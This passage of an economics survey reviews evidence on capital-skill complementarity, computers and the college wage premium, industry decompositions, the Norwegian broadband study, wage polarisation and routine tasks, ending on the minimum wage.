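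With the net labour share, the model fits the skill premium slightly better and gives more realistic returns on equipment. Complementarity is also a little stronger, with an elasticity between equipment and skilled labour of 0.72 instead of 0.76. On either measure of the labour share, this elasticity is still about 0.10 higher for the longer period than for the shorter one, because the original parameters imply a rising labour share and neither measure rose.

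It is less clear that the technology itself changed. Ohanian and colleagues suggest that newer equipment, including AI, may have begun to replace skilled work. They also list other proposed explanations for the fall in labour's share, such as offshoring and growing concentration within industries. If large firms gained market power, part of what the model counts as payment to capital is monopoly profit. The estimation would then change ρ to fit a fall in the labour share unrelated to how equipment and graduates work together.

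### A dispute over returns to capital

In a discussion paper, Maliar, Maliar and Tsener (2020) re-estimated the model on data for 1963 to 2017 and obtained elasticities of 1.71 and 0.76, almost the same as those of Ohanian and colleagues. But Ohanian and colleagues object that the paper's estimates imply returns on capital of around 35 to 40 per cent a year. Their own estimates imply a little over 10 per cent since the early 2000s, which is closer to an outside estimate of about 8 per cent.

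Returns of 35 to 40 per cent are implausible. In the data Maliar, Maliar and Tsener use, labour receives about 65 per cent of income and capital receives the other 35 per cent. Capital could earn a return of 35 per cent or more after depreciation only if the whole capital stock were worth less than one year's output. They therefore seem to have mismeasured capital. Since the two sets of elasticities are so similar, the error probably has little effect on the case for complementarity.

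In the 2022 version, Maliar, Maliar and Tsener acknowledge that the model does not reproduce the falling labour share. When they imposed a steeper fall, the elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labour rose slightly, to 0.79, and the fit to the skill premium barely changed. They interpret their higher elasticities as a sign that complementarity matters more than it used to. But a higher elasticity between equipment and skilled labour makes complementarity matter less for any given amount of equipment, so a larger role would have to come from the faster growth of equipment.

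Maliar, Maliar and Tsener describe the premium as rising continuously after 1992, although the gap between college and high school wages nearly stopped growing around 2000. Part of the difference may arise because their unskilled group includes everyone without a degree, from school dropouts to people with some college. They also projected the trends in equipment and hours, and predicted that the premium would keep rising until 2037, but more slowly. The college premium fell between 2022 and 2026, which is early evidence against that forecast.

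### Estimates for industries and countries

Estimating the model by industry gives more variation than a single national series. Valdes-Bobes found complementarity in 44 of 53 American industries for 1988 to 2018, but the parameters differ greatly between industries. In legal services, θ is 1.0 and ρ is 0.11, so unskilled workers are perfect substitutes for the composite. In food manufacturing, θ is −1.31 and ρ is −1.38, so there is almost no complementarity.

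He could decompose the growth of the premium for only 28 industries. In 22 of them, complementarity raised the premium by more than the growing supply of graduates lowered it. The six exceptions were three mining industries, food manufacturing, motor vehicles and retail.

The October 2025 draft puts the median contribution of complementarity at 1,261 per cent of the premium's growth and that of supply at −685 per cent. Percentages like these arise when large opposing effects are divided by a very small change in the premium, so they are a poor guide to the size of either effect. The draft also swaps Krusell's two exponents when it discusses typical values, and the model would have no complementarity with the swapped values.

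A more fundamental problem with industry estimates is that the elasticities may be biased, because an industry's skilled hours depend partly on its demand for skill. Economists can treat the national supply of graduates as given, but a single industry can hire more graduates from other industries. Valdes-Bobes also keeps the assumption that workers' efficiency has no trend.

Taniguchi and Yamada dropped that assumption. They used data on 14 OECD countries from 1970 to 2005, divided each economy into goods and services, and replaced equipment with information and communication technology (ICT) capital. They allowed technology to favour one input over another, at a pace that differed between countries and sectors. They could estimate this because ICT capital and the number of graduates grew at different times and speeds in different countries. The premium rose in five countries, including the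 United States and Germany, fell in Austria, Finland and Sweden, and had no clear trend in the other six.

They dealt with the problem that firms choose their own inputs by predicting input growth in each country's goods sector from the country's mix of service industries and the growth of those industries abroad. They did the reverse for services. The idea is that when service firms hire more graduates, they reduce the supply of graduates to manufacturers without changing manufacturers' demand for them.

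Taniguchi and Yamada estimate θ at 0.888 and ρ at −0.162, implying elasticities of about 8.9 between unskilled labour and the composite and 0.86 between ICT capital and skilled labour. When they assume neutral technical change, the estimates are 0.642 and −0.053. Allowing for biased technical change widens the gap between θ and ρ from 0.70 to 1.05, although one might expect it to shrink given Acemoglu's warning. The estimates are similar for goods and services, and hardly change when they control for the share of workers covered by collective bargaining. In most of the countries, observed quantities of ICT capital and labour account for most of the change in the premium.

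These results are a better answer to the objection about trends than any estimate from American data alone. Their weak point is the method for predicting inputs. Computers reached manufacturers and service firms in the same years, so growth in one sector may reflect a change in demand that also affected the other.

Other studies find a larger role for unmeasured technology. Taniguchi and Yamada cite work by Marta Ruiz-Arranz, which also separates information technology from other capital but uses a different type of production function. In her estimates, unobserved factors account for more than half of the rise in the American premium between 1965 and 1999. A 2020 study by Alejandro Perez-Laborda and Fidel Perez-Sebastian found similar results in many American sectors.

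*Capital-skill complementarity in firms and in the aggregate economy* uses data on French firms to estimate how easily individual firms substitute one input for another, then combines these elasticities with the ease of substitution between firms and between sectors. The method places no restriction on the trend in skill-biased productivity in firms, industries or the whole economy. Complementarity is substantial but too weak to explain the whole rise in demand for highly skilled workers, and skill-biased technical change outside equipment also explains a large part of it. The exact division may differ in the United States, but this is stronger evidence on the role of equipment than an estimate that assumes there is no such trend.

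## Evidence from industries, firms and workers that adopted computers

National data can show that demand for graduates grew, but not in which industries or firms. If computers were the cause, demand should have grown most in those that used them most. Before testing this, economists measured how much of the growth took place within industries and how much came from shifts between them.

### Shifts within and between industries

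Suppose an economy has 100 workers, all in steelworks or hospitals. Over ten years the hospitals expand, the steelworks shrink, and graduates become a larger share of the workforce in both.

| | Workers before | Graduates before | Workers after | Graduates after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | 60 | 6 (10%) | 50 | 8 (16%) |
| Hospitals | 40 | 16 (40%) | 50 | 22 (44%) |
| Total | 100 | 22 (22%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |

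Graduates' share of all workers rises by 8 percentage points. To split this change, let nₖ be industry k's share of all workers and cₖ the share of graduates among its own workers. A bar marks the average of the first and last values, and Δ the change between them. Then:

**change in graduates' share = Σ c̄ₖ Δnₖ + Σ n̄ₖ Δcₖ**

The first sum is the between-industry part. Hospitals' share of employment rises by 10 points, and graduates average 42 per cent of their workers, which adds 4.2 points. Steelworks' share falls by 10 points, and graduates average 13 per cent of their workers, which subtracts 1.3 points. The second sum is the within-industry part. The graduate share in steelworks rises by 6 points, and steelworks average 55 per cent of employment, which adds 3.3 points. Hospitals add 1.8 points. Movement between industries therefore accounts for 2.9 points of the rise, and changes within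 them for 5.1.

We can't tell from this split alone what happened to demand, because employers also hire more graduates when graduates become cheaper. Suppose instead that the number of graduates stays at 22, but customers want more health care and less steel, so that each industry ends up with 50 workers. If graduates kept their old share of jobs in each industry, steel would need 5 and health care 20, three more in total than the economy has. Employers bid up graduates' pay until steel employs, say, 4 and health care 18. Graduates now earn more relative to other workers, but make up a smaller share of the workforce in both industries.

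Katz and Murphy found that graduates' share of employment rose in almost every American industry between 1963 and 1987. The same was true of the 1980s alone, when graduates' relative wage was rising fastest. If demand had shifted only between industries, the rise in their relative wage should have lowered their share of employment within each industry. Demand for graduates must therefore have grown within industries.

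Demand for skilled workers could also have grown because employment shifted between industries. "Basic" manufacturing, which includes cars and machinery, fell from 17.1 per cent of hours worked in the late 1960s to 12.0 per cent by the end of the period, while finance and professional, medical and business services rose from 13.4 to 21.5 per cent. To measure the effect of these shifts, Katz and Murphy divided the economy into 150 cells, one for each of three broad occupations in 50 industries. For each group of workers, they averaged the growth of the cells, giving most weight to those where the group usually worked. The measure also captures some of the change inside industries, because a steel company that replaces production jobs with professional ones shrinks one cell and expands another.

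Between 1967 and 1987, shifts in employment between industries and occupations raised demand for male graduates by more than 30 per cent relative to men with twelve or fewer years of schooling. These shifts accounted for only about a third of the growth in demand that Katz and Murphy needed to reconcile the college premium with the supply of graduates. The rest occurred as employers hired more graduates for the same broad occupation in the same industry. Katz and Murphy thought skill-biased technical change was the likely reason, but they had no direct measure of technology.

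The measure understates the between-industry shift in the 1980s because when graduates' wages rise, what they produce becomes more expensive and customers buy less of it.

### The effect of foreign trade

The United States ran large trade deficits in the 1980s, and many people blamed imports for the falling pay of factory workers. Katz and Murphy estimated how many workers of each type American manufacturers would have needed to produce the country's net imports. They made one estimate assuming that imports displaced all the workers in an industry alike, and another assuming that imports displaced only production workers.

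Before 1979 trade changed demand for each group of workers by less than 1 per cent of the group's employment. Between 1979 and 1985 it lowered demand for women without a high school diploma by 2.2 to 4.0 per cent, because many of them made clothing and textiles. Among men, it raised demand for college graduates relative to high school graduates by only 0.8 to 2.2 per cent. The supply of college graduates relative to high school graduates grew by about 20 log points between 1979 and 1987, so trade on this scale could not have kept the relative wage of college graduates from falling, let alone raised it.

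The calculation counts only the labour needed to make traded goods, so it omits cases where employers hold down wages by threatening to move production abroad. It also relies on the assumption that American factories would make the imported goods with their usual mix of workers, but the goods a country imports may be those that need the least skill.

### Demand for graduates from 1940 to 1996

Autor, Katz and Krueger, in *Computing Inequality* (1998), used censuses and household surveys to follow demand for educated workers over a longer period. They distinguish the claim that technology has raised this demand for many decades from the claim that it began to do so faster around the 1980s. Evidence for the first claim does not support the second. For example, electricity and new production methods greatly increased demand for educated workers in American manufacturing between 1909 and 1929.

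The table gives their figures in log points a year. They calculated demand from wages and supplies in the usual way, using an elasticity of substitution of 1.4.

| | 1940–50 | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–80 | 1980–90 | 1990–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College premium | −1.86 | 0.83 | 0.69 | −0.74 | 1.51 | 0.40 |
| Relative supply of college equivalents | 2.35 | 2.91 | 2.55 | 4.99 | 2.53 | 2.41 |
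| Implied relative demand | −0.25 | 4.08 | 3.52 | 3.95 | 4.65 | 2.97 |

Relative demand grew by 2.45 log points a year from 1940 to 1970 and by 3.99 from 1970 to 1996. Most of this apparent acceleration in the computer age comes from the unusual wage compression of the 1940s. From 1950 to 1970 demand grew by 3.8 log points a year, nearly as fast as after 1970. Growth also slowed in the 1990s. Autor and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the data whether growth in overall demand had accelerated.

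The within-industry part accelerated more clearly. The next table splits the growth in graduates' shares of employment and of the wage bill (all wages paid) across 140 industries, in percentage points a year. The wage bill is the better guide to demand because it includes changes in graduates' pay as well as their numbers.

| | 1960–70 | 1970–80 | 1980–90 | 1990–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between industries | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
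| Employment, within industries | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Wage bill, between industries | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Wage bill, within industries | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Within-industry part of wage-bill growth | 45% | 84% | 70% | 85% |

In the 1960s more than half of the growth came from movement between industries, mainly because schools and government were expanding. From 1970 onwards most of it occurred within industries. The figures for the 1990s are less certain because the surveys changed their questions about education, but the within-industry share is even higher in another pair of surveys.

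Growth in graduates' share of the wage bill also sped up at different times in different sectors, consistent with when each adopted computers. Banks and other service firms began using mainframes in the late 1950s and early 1960s, while microprocessors became common in factory machinery only in the 1970s. Outside manufacturing, the within-industry growth of graduates' wage-bill share rose from 0.21 points a year in the 1960s to 0.59 in the 1970s. In manufacturing, the sharper rise came a decade later, from 0.47 points a year in the 1970s to 0.75 in the 1980s.

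### Did computer users hire more graduates?

In 1984 a quarter of American workers used a computer keyboard at work. By 1993 nearly half did, and the share was 70 per cent among college graduates and 35 per cent among high school graduates. Computers spread rapidly in legal services and advertising but remained rare in logging and bowling alleys.

Autor and colleagues used four data sets to test whether industries that adopted more computers also shifted further towards skilled workers. The table gives the main coefficient from each data set. The outcome is always the annual change, in percentage points, in skilled workers' share of employment or of the wage bill.

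| Industries | Measure of computers | Measure of skill | Coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 191 industries, 1979–93 | Rise in the share of workers using one, 1984–93, per 10 points | Graduates' share of employment | 0.152 (0.025) |
| 140 industries, 1980–90 | The same | Graduates' share of the wage bill | 0.147 (0.046) |
| 41 industries, 1960–90 | Log of computer investment per worker in the five years before each decade | Graduates' share of the wage bill | 0.161 (0.018) |
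| 450 manufacturing industries, 1959–89 | Computers' share of all investment | Non-production workers' share of the wage bill | 2.862 (0.620) |

The first coefficient means that if computer use rose by 10 points more in one industry than in another, college graduates' share of employment rose by an extra 0.15 points a year, or about 2 points over the whole period. High school graduates' share fell relative to other industries where computer use rose more, with a coefficient of −0.301. The estimated effect on high school dropouts was positive only because industries that adopted many computers already employed few dropouts, so their share had little room to fall. This effect disappeared once Autor and colleagues controlled for each industry's average schooling in 1974.

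In the 41-industry data, graduates' share of the wage bill also grew faster in manufacturing industries where capital per worker grew faster. Outside manufacturing, growth in the graduate share was strongly associated with computer investment but had almost no association with total capital per worker. The results were nearly the same when Autor and colleagues used equipment in place of all capital. This pattern fits poorly with the Krusell model, which treats a lorry and a computer of equal value as the same input.

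Some of the apparent effect of computers may come from research, because firms that do a lot of research buy computers and also hire graduates. When Autor and colleagues added research spending for 14 groups of manufacturing industries, the coefficient on computer investment was 0.076, with a standard error of 0.044. This was about half the coefficient without research spending, though that estimate used slightly finer industry groups.

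The 450 manufacturing industries come from Berman, Bound and Griliches (1994), who used them in *Changes in the Demand for Skilled Labor within U.S. Manufacturing* to study the 1980s. Data at this level of detail do not record education, so they compared production workers with everyone else, including managers, engineers and clerks. This measure is rough because it counts a filing clerk as skilled and a toolmaker as unskilled. The shift away from production workers took place mostly within industries. If trade or military spending had caused the shift by changing what factories sold, jobs would have moved between industries instead. The shift was also larger in industries that spent more on computers and research. Berman and colleagues concluded that the main cause was technology that saves production labour.

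Autor and colleagues extended this work back to 1959. Non-production workers' share of the manufacturing wage bill grew by 0.13 percentage points a year in the 1970s and by 0.38 in the 1980s. Computers' share of investment rose from 2.6 to 5.7 per cent between the two decades. Multiplying this increase by its coefficient of 2.862 gives 0.09 points a year, or 36 per cent of the acceleration in the wage-bill share's growth.

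They also tested trade more directly than Katz and Murphy had. Industries facing faster growth in imports did not shift noticeably further towards non-production workers. Industries that bought more of their inputs abroad did shift further, but the association became weak and imprecise once the regression included computers. Factories seem to have computerised and moved work abroad at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

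The best-known figure from this research comes from the 1997 working paper, which estimated that computers might explain as much as 30 to 50 per cent of the increase in the growth of demand for skilled workers after 1970. That increase is much smaller than the total growth in demand. In the published figures, demand growth rose by about 1.5 log points a year after 1970, and 30 to 50 per cent of that is 0.5 to 0.8 log points, or between an eighth and a fifth of all the growth in demand. NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, a summary for general readers, states that the computer revolution explains the growing wage gap "to a substantial extent", which is a stronger claim than this estimate can support.

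### What a comparison of industries cannot show

An industry may buy computers because it is hiring more graduates. A law firm that hires more lawyers will buy more computers for them, even if the computers do nothing to raise demand for lawyers. Autor and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using computer investment from the five years before each decade. This excludes computers bought for graduates hired during the decade, unless firms planned ahead. But an industry that had been hiring graduates for years could still have bought computers for the earlier hires before the decade began.

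Factory data show that the concern is real. Autor and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske, who found that plants with more educated workers were more likely to adopt automated machinery, but that adopting it had little relation to later changes in the plants' skill mix. Computer investment, however, was associated with a growing share of skilled workers.

Another possibility is that the industries that adopted computers were already moving towards graduates faster than others. Autor and colleagues checked this by relating the growth of computer use between 1984 and 1993 to changes in graduates' wage-bill share in earlier decades as well. The coefficient was 0.071 for the 1960s, 0.127 for the 1970s, 0.147 for the 1980s and 0.289 for 1990–96. About half of the association found in the 1980s was therefore already present in the 1960s, before personal computers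 existed. The increase since then is consistent with computers having added to an older trend.

The manufacturing data show no such increase, as the coefficient on computers' share of investment was 2.20 for 1959–69 and 2.19 for 1979–89. The 1960s figure uses computer purchases made in 1977, which cannot have affected hiring a decade earlier. Those purchases may partly be a proxy for earlier use of mainframes, but they may also identify industries that would have hired more non-production workers even without computers.

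Even if computers raised the share of graduates within each industry, these effects could not be added up to give a national effect, because the number of graduates in the country depends mainly on how many people went to college years before. Computers could have changed which industries hired graduates and what they earned without producing many more of them. In the 191-industry regression, an industry with no growth in computer use would have raised its share of graduates by only 0.03 percentage points a year, compared with an actual average of 0.36. This difference therefore does not show that computers caused more than nine tenths of the national increase in graduate employment.

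Autor and colleagues conclude only that whatever caused the rapid shift towards graduates within industries was strongest in the industries that used computers most.

### Growth that moves spending towards graduates' work

Part of the demand for graduates may come from rising incomes rather than from technology that favours them. As countries grow richer, they spend more of their income on health care, education, finance and business services, which employ many graduates. Buera, Kaboski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Skill-Biased Structural Change* that economists had underestimated the effect of this shift between industries.

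General productivity growth doesn't change the college premium in a model with one production function for the whole economy, but it can in a model with two sectors. Suppose factories learn to make twice as many goods with the same workers, while hospitals and schools improve little. If households do not want twice as many goods, factories need fewer workers, and spending and jobs move to hospitals and schools. Graduates make up a larger share of the workforce there, so the college premium rises even though no technology has made graduates more productive relative to other workers.

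Buera and colleagues looked for this pattern in 15 rich countries between 1970 and 2005. When income per person doubled, the share of labour income earned in the four most skill-intensive sectors typically rose by about 15 percentage points. These sectors' prices also rose relative to other prices. In the United States, richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on what these sectors produce. Slower productivity growth in these sectors and higher household incomes therefore both seem to have contributed to the rise in their share of labour income.

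They then fitted a two-sector model to the United States for 1977 to 2005, when the wage of college graduates rose from 1.33 to 1.88 times that of everyone else. With no change in technology, the growing supply of graduates would have lowered the ratio to 0.87, so technology must have raised it by 1.01. Of this 1.01, 18 to 24 per cent came from improvements that favoured neither type of worker within a sector. In an earlier version of the paper, the figure was 25 to 30 per cent. For ten other rich countries, it ranged from about 15 to almost 50 per cent.

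Buera and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match the observed premium exactly, so how the model divides the rise between causes depends on its assumptions. One assumption is where to draw the line between the two sectors, although broader definitions of the skill-intensive sector gave similar results. With only two sectors, the model also counts any movement of work between industries in the same sector as technical change favouring graduates.

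The result conflicts less with the earlier studies than it first appears to. Autor and colleagues attribute a little over a fifth of the growth in graduates' share of the wage bill between 1970 and 1996 to movement between industries. The two calculations measure different things, but in both, more than three quarters of the change occurs within industries or sectors. Buera and colleagues mainly add that ordinary economic growth can cause the rest, so this shift between sectors should continue for as long as people spend their additional income on services that need graduates.

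### Computers, pencils and pay

If computers raise the value of skilled work, one might expect people who use them to earn more. Alan Krueger tested this in 1993 with American household surveys. Among workers with the same education, experience and other recorded characteristics, those who used a computer at work earned about 17 log points more in 1984. Autor and colleagues report a gap of 20 log points for 1993.

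If computers caused this wage gap between users and non-users, they would have added 3.9 log points (0.17 × 22.9) to the college premium in 1984, when 42.1 per cent of college graduates and 19.2 per cent of high school graduates used one. In 1993, when the shares were 70.2 and 34.6 per cent, they would have added 7.1 log points. Computer use would therefore have raised the premium by about 0.4 log points a year, compared with an actual rise of 1.5 a year in the 1980s.

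But employers may have given computers to people who were already better paid. In 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke repeated the exercise with German surveys that asked about many kinds of tools. The wage gap for computer users was about as large as in the United States. Workers who used calculators, telephones or pencils, or who sat down to work, also earned much more than apparently similar workers. Almost everyone can use a pencil, so that skill cannot be scarce enough to earn much extra pay. Pencil users must have had better jobs or abilities that the surveys did not record, and the same may be true of computer users.

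The gap's small rise between 1984 and 1993 does not support Krueger's interpretation. As computers reached less exceptional workers, the average ability of users would have fallen, but so would the average ability of the people left without computers, as with the expansion of colleges. The effect on the gap is therefore unclear.

The pencil result therefore removes the best evidence that computer skills themselves earned a large return. It does much less to undermine the view that computers raised demand for graduates. Autor and colleagues had in mind a broader change, in which computers take over routine clerical and production work and allow firms to reorganise the rest. An insurance company might use software to process simple claims and give its remaining staff the difficult ones. Employees who exercise judgement then become more valuable, whether or not they use a computer themselves.

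Some firm data fit this description. Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that American firms that used more information technology employed more educated people, spent more on training and left more decisions to ordinary staff. But well-run firms might do all of these things, so comparing firms has the same weakness as comparing pencil users. To avoid it, researchers need cases where technology arrived in some places and not in others for reasons unrelated to the people who work there.

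### The arrival of broadband in Norway

Norway's broadband rollout came close to such a test. In the late 1990s its parliament decided that every part of the country should have broadband internet at the same price. Money was limited, and mountains and fjords made cables expensive to lay, so broadband reached different municipalities in different years. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) used these differences in timing to study broadband's effects between 2001 and 2007.

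Norwegian registers allowed them to link workers to their employers and to follow the wages, education and employment of almost the whole adult population. They knew what share of households in each municipality could get broadband each year, whether or not they bought it. For a sample of firms they also knew whether the firm itself had it. They defined skilled workers as those with a college or university degree. Their basic equation for wages has this form:

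**log wage = skill group + (skill group × broadband availability) + controls + municipality + year**

The municipality term removes permanent differences between places, such as Oslo's higher wages, and the year term removes changes that affected the whole country. The second term measures whether the wages of skilled and unskilled workers changed when broadband reached their municipality, compared with places where availability did not change at that time.

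As broadband became available, the wages and employment of skilled workers rose, while those of unskilled workers fell. Firms' output also became more responsive to the amount of skilled labour they used and less responsive to the amount of unskilled labour.

This comparison would be misleading if broadband had come first to places where graduates' pay was already rising faster than other workers' pay. Akerman and colleagues found that when a municipality got broadband was unrelated to its earlier growth in wages and employment, its industries or the skills of its workers. More urban places got broadband earlier until 2002, but leaving out the largest cities, or allowing urban areas to follow their own trends, barely changed the results. There was also little evidence that the results arose because broadband changed what people bought, or because it raised pay only in telecommunications and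 computing firms.

Firms that already had computers and skilled workers adopted broadband sooner once it was available, so a simple comparison of firms with and without broadband would have mixed the effect of the technology with the advantages of the firms that chose it. The same reverse causation makes industry comparisons hard to interpret. Akerman and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing places according to when broadband became available.

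Wages changed less than productivity, so firms kept a substantial part of the gain, at least at first. Wages therefore do not seem to have equalled marginal products in the short run, and changes in the skill premium may understate how much a new technology favours skilled workers.

The losses of unskilled workers are harder to reconcile with the published estimates of the Krusell model, in which new equipment raises unskilled pay. According to What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews research on local economic policy, an earlier version of the study explained that broadband took over some of unskilled workers' tasks, and they moved to others at which they were less productive. The study estimates losses relative to other municipalities, so it does not show that broadband made unskilled Norwegians poorer overall. If broadband also made goods cheaper or raised productivity throughout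 the country, the year term would absorb that gain.

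## Wage changes that two skill types do not explain

The pay of unskilled Norwegians may have fallen only relative to that of skilled workers, but during the 1980s the pay of many American men without degrees fell in absolute terms. This absolute fall is hard to explain with a production function that has only two skill types.

### Falling real wages

Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, call this two-type production function the canonical model. In it, technology that makes skilled workers more productive always raises the unskilled wage. Skilled workers' productivity, A_H, affects that wage only through output, Y, which enters the wage formula with an exponent of 1/σ. If S is skilled workers' share of all wages, a one per cent rise in A_H raises output by S per cent and the unskilled wage by S/σ per cent. With S at 0.4 and σ at 1.41, a 10 per cent rise in A_H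 raises the unskilled wage by about 2.8 per cent and the skilled wage by about 5.7 per cent. Unskilled workers gain because their labour becomes scarcer relative to output, and a larger number of graduates helps them in the same way.

The fall in American high school workers' real wages between 1979 and 1987 is hard to reconcile with the two-skill model. Over that period, the college premium rose by 11.7 log points while the relative supply of graduates grew by about 20 log points. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.41, graduates' relative productivity had to grow by about 11 log points a year to produce that rise in the premium. If the productivity of high school workers, A_L, had stayed constant, their real wage would have risen by nearly 4 log points a year, but it fell by 0.5 log points a year. The model can match both groups' wages only if A_L fell by about 4.3 log points a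 year, which would make an hour of high school labour 29 per cent less productive in 1987 than in 1979. An elasticity of 4 reduces the required fall to about 1 log point a year, but even that is hard to explain, since nothing suggests that these workers were getting worse at their jobs.

Katz and Murphy found that the young men whose wages fell most were becoming scarcer, so a glut of unskilled workers is unlikely to have caused the fall. The table shows changes between 1979 and 1987, in log points, for men with up to five years of experience.

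| Schooling | Real weekly wage | Share of labour supply |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 years | −15.8 | −53.3 |
| High school diploma | −19.8 | −40.9 |
| College degree | 10.8 | −12.7 |

Employers were hiring far fewer young men without degrees and paying them less, so demand for them must have fallen in absolute terms.

The best defence of the model is that pay had stopped growing for workers in general. Autor, Katz and Kearney found that the average real wage, adjusted for changes in the workforce, stagnated or fell from 1971 to 1995 and then grew quickly until 2005. If productivity grew slowly for reasons unrelated to skill, small wage gains could have become small losses. That may be enough to explain the fall of 4 log points for high school graduates as a whole, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the fall of 20 log points among young men. Women's real wages also rose by 6.1 log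 points over the same eight years while men's fell by 2.4, which suggests that the jobs men held were part of the cause.

More equipment also raises the unskilled wage at the published estimates of the Krusell model, so it does not explain why these men's pay fell. Something else must have lowered it, either by weakening their bargaining position or by taking over their work.

### Growing gaps among similar workers

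Wages also became more unequal among workers whom the model treats as identical. Katz and Murphy found that, among workers of the same sex, education and experience, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of wages grew by 26 log points for men and 21 for women between 1963 and 1987. For example, if the 90th-percentile wage were 2.5 times the 10th, an increase of 26 log points would raise that ratio to 3.2.

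The two-type model treats workers of the same type as perfect substitutes, so the pay gap between two such workers can grow only if the gap in their abilities grows.

Wage inequality among workers with similar education and experience grew fairly smoothly from the early 1970s, even while the college premium was falling. Katz and Murphy concluded that the two trends were somewhat distinct.

One possible explanation is that demand for skill, broadly defined, was already growing in the 1970s. Employers pay for qualities that surveys do not record, such as good judgement or reliability. If these became more valuable then, pay would have become more unequal straight away among otherwise similar workers. The pay gap between education groups could still have narrowed for a decade, because colleges were producing graduates so quickly. This explanation seems reasonable, but it requires schooling and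 unrecorded skill to have separate prices, so a model with only two types of worker is not enough.

The evidence for the 1970s also depends on the survey. Katz and Murphy used the March surveys, which ask about earnings over the previous year. Autor, Katz and Kearney also used surveys that ask about current pay, and found that within-group inequality in those surveys was flat during the 1970s. They found that within-group inequality and the college premium moved closely together only from 1979 to 1987. In the 1990s the premium continued to rise while within-group inequality levelled off. The two trends therefore diverge in both sets of surveys, but it is less certain that within-group inequality started rising a decade earlier than it appeared from the 1992 study.

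### The shrinking middle

After 1987, wage inequality kept growing in the top half of the distribution but not in the bottom half, a pattern economists call polarisation. Among men, the gap between the 90th percentile and the median grew by about one log point a year from 1980 to 2005. The gap between the median and the 10th percentile widened sharply in the early 1980s but stopped growing after 1987, and in men's hourly pay it shrank.

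Wages by education follow a similar pattern. From 1979 to 2005, the wages of men with postgraduate degrees rose fairly steadily relative to those of high school graduates, by 43.1 log points in total. Men with only a four-year degree gained 13.3 log points between 1979 and 1987, but only 4.5 between 1988 and 1997. The wages of high school dropouts stopped falling relative to those of high school graduates after 1997.

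No change in the college premium can produce polarisation if there are only two types of labour. Consider a worker in the middle of the distribution, such as someone with some college, who supplies a units of high school labour and b units of college labour per hour:

w_M = a w_L + b w_H

Dividing by each of the other two wages gives:

w_M/w_L = a + b(w_H/w_L) and w_M/w_H = a(w_L/w_H) + b

If the premium w_H/w_L rises, the middle worker's wage rises relative to the unskilled wage and falls relative to the skilled wage. If the premium falls, the reverse happens. As long as a and b are positive and fixed, the middle worker's wage cannot fall relative to both at once.

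Employment changed in the same way as wages. Autor, Katz and Kearney ranked occupations in the US census by the average schooling of their workers. In the 1980s the least skilled occupations lost employment share, the most skilled gained it, and the change rose steadily with skill in between. In the 1990s employment share grew rapidly in occupations above the 75th percentile, shrank in those between the 30th and 75th, and held steady or grew in those at the bottom. Wages followed a similar U-shape, growing faster below the 30th percentile and above the 80th than between them.

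Both pay and employment were weak in middle-skill jobs, which points to weaker demand. If workers had instead become less willing to take these jobs, employers would have had to pay more to fill them. Autor and his co-authors tested this by comparing employment growth at each percentile of occupational skill with wage growth at the same percentile of the wage distribution. In both decades, a percentile with one log point more wage growth had about three log points more employment growth. But the estimate for the 1990s is only 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The comparison is also rough, because a percentile of jobs ranked by schooling does not contain the same people as a percentile of workers ranked by wages.

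### Routine work

In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed an explanation based on what computers can do. In the 1970s, bookkeeping and long-distance lorry driving were both ordinary jobs for people with a high school diploma. Software took over much of the bookkeeping but very little of the driving, because bookkeeping follows rules that a programmer can write down, while driving relies on sight and judgement that nobody then knew how to program. The schooling a job required therefore did not reliably predict whether a computer of that period could do it.

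Routine work follows explicit rules, whether it involves processing invoices or repeating the same movement on an assembly line. Computers replaced people in this work, but made professionals and managers more productive at abstract tasks, such as solving problems or persuading clients, by giving them cheap information. Computers had little direct effect on manual tasks in jobs such as cleaning, guarding buildings and caring for patients, which require people to adapt to their surroundings and to one another.

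A simple production function shows how this can lower wages. Let R be hours of routine labour, C the amount of routine work done by computers, N hours of non-routine labour, and γ a number between 0 and 1.

Y = (R + C)^(1−γ) × N^γ

Because computers and routine workers do exactly the same job here, routine workers can earn no more than it costs to have a computer do their work. When that cost falls by 10 per cent, so does the routine wage. Firms then use more routine work, which makes each non-routine hour more valuable. If γ is 0.6, the non-routine wage rises by about 7 per cent. Some routine workers will move to other jobs, which spreads the loss.

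Polarisation follows if routine jobs lie in the middle of the skill distribution. Autor, Katz and Kearney checked this with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government guide to what each job involves. Occupations with more educated workers involved steadily more abstract work and less manual work. Routine work was most common between the 20th and 60th percentiles of skill. Other researchers had found a similar loss of middle-skill jobs in Britain between 1975 and 2000, and in West Germany between 1979 and 1999.

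The theory predicts wages in low-paid jobs less clearly than it predicts the loss of middle-paid jobs. Clerks who lose their jobs may look for work as cleaners or carers, which would lower pay in those jobs unless demand for cleaning and care also grows.

Computers were already spreading through offices and factories in the 1980s, when the pay of the lowest-paid workers fell furthest behind. If computers did little direct harm to manual jobs, something else must have lowered their pay.

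### The minimum wage and a changing workforce

The fall in the real minimum wage is one possible explanation. In 2002 David Card and John DiNardo argued that it explained much of the growth in overall wage inequality. In their account, inequality rose sharply in the early 1980s and levelled off by the middle of the decade. This is hard to reconcile with computers as the main cause, since computer technology kept advancing rapidly through the 1990s.

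Between 1973 and 2005, the real federal minimum wage by itself statistically accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of hourly pay. When the minimum was 10 log points lower, the gap was 7.4 log points wider.

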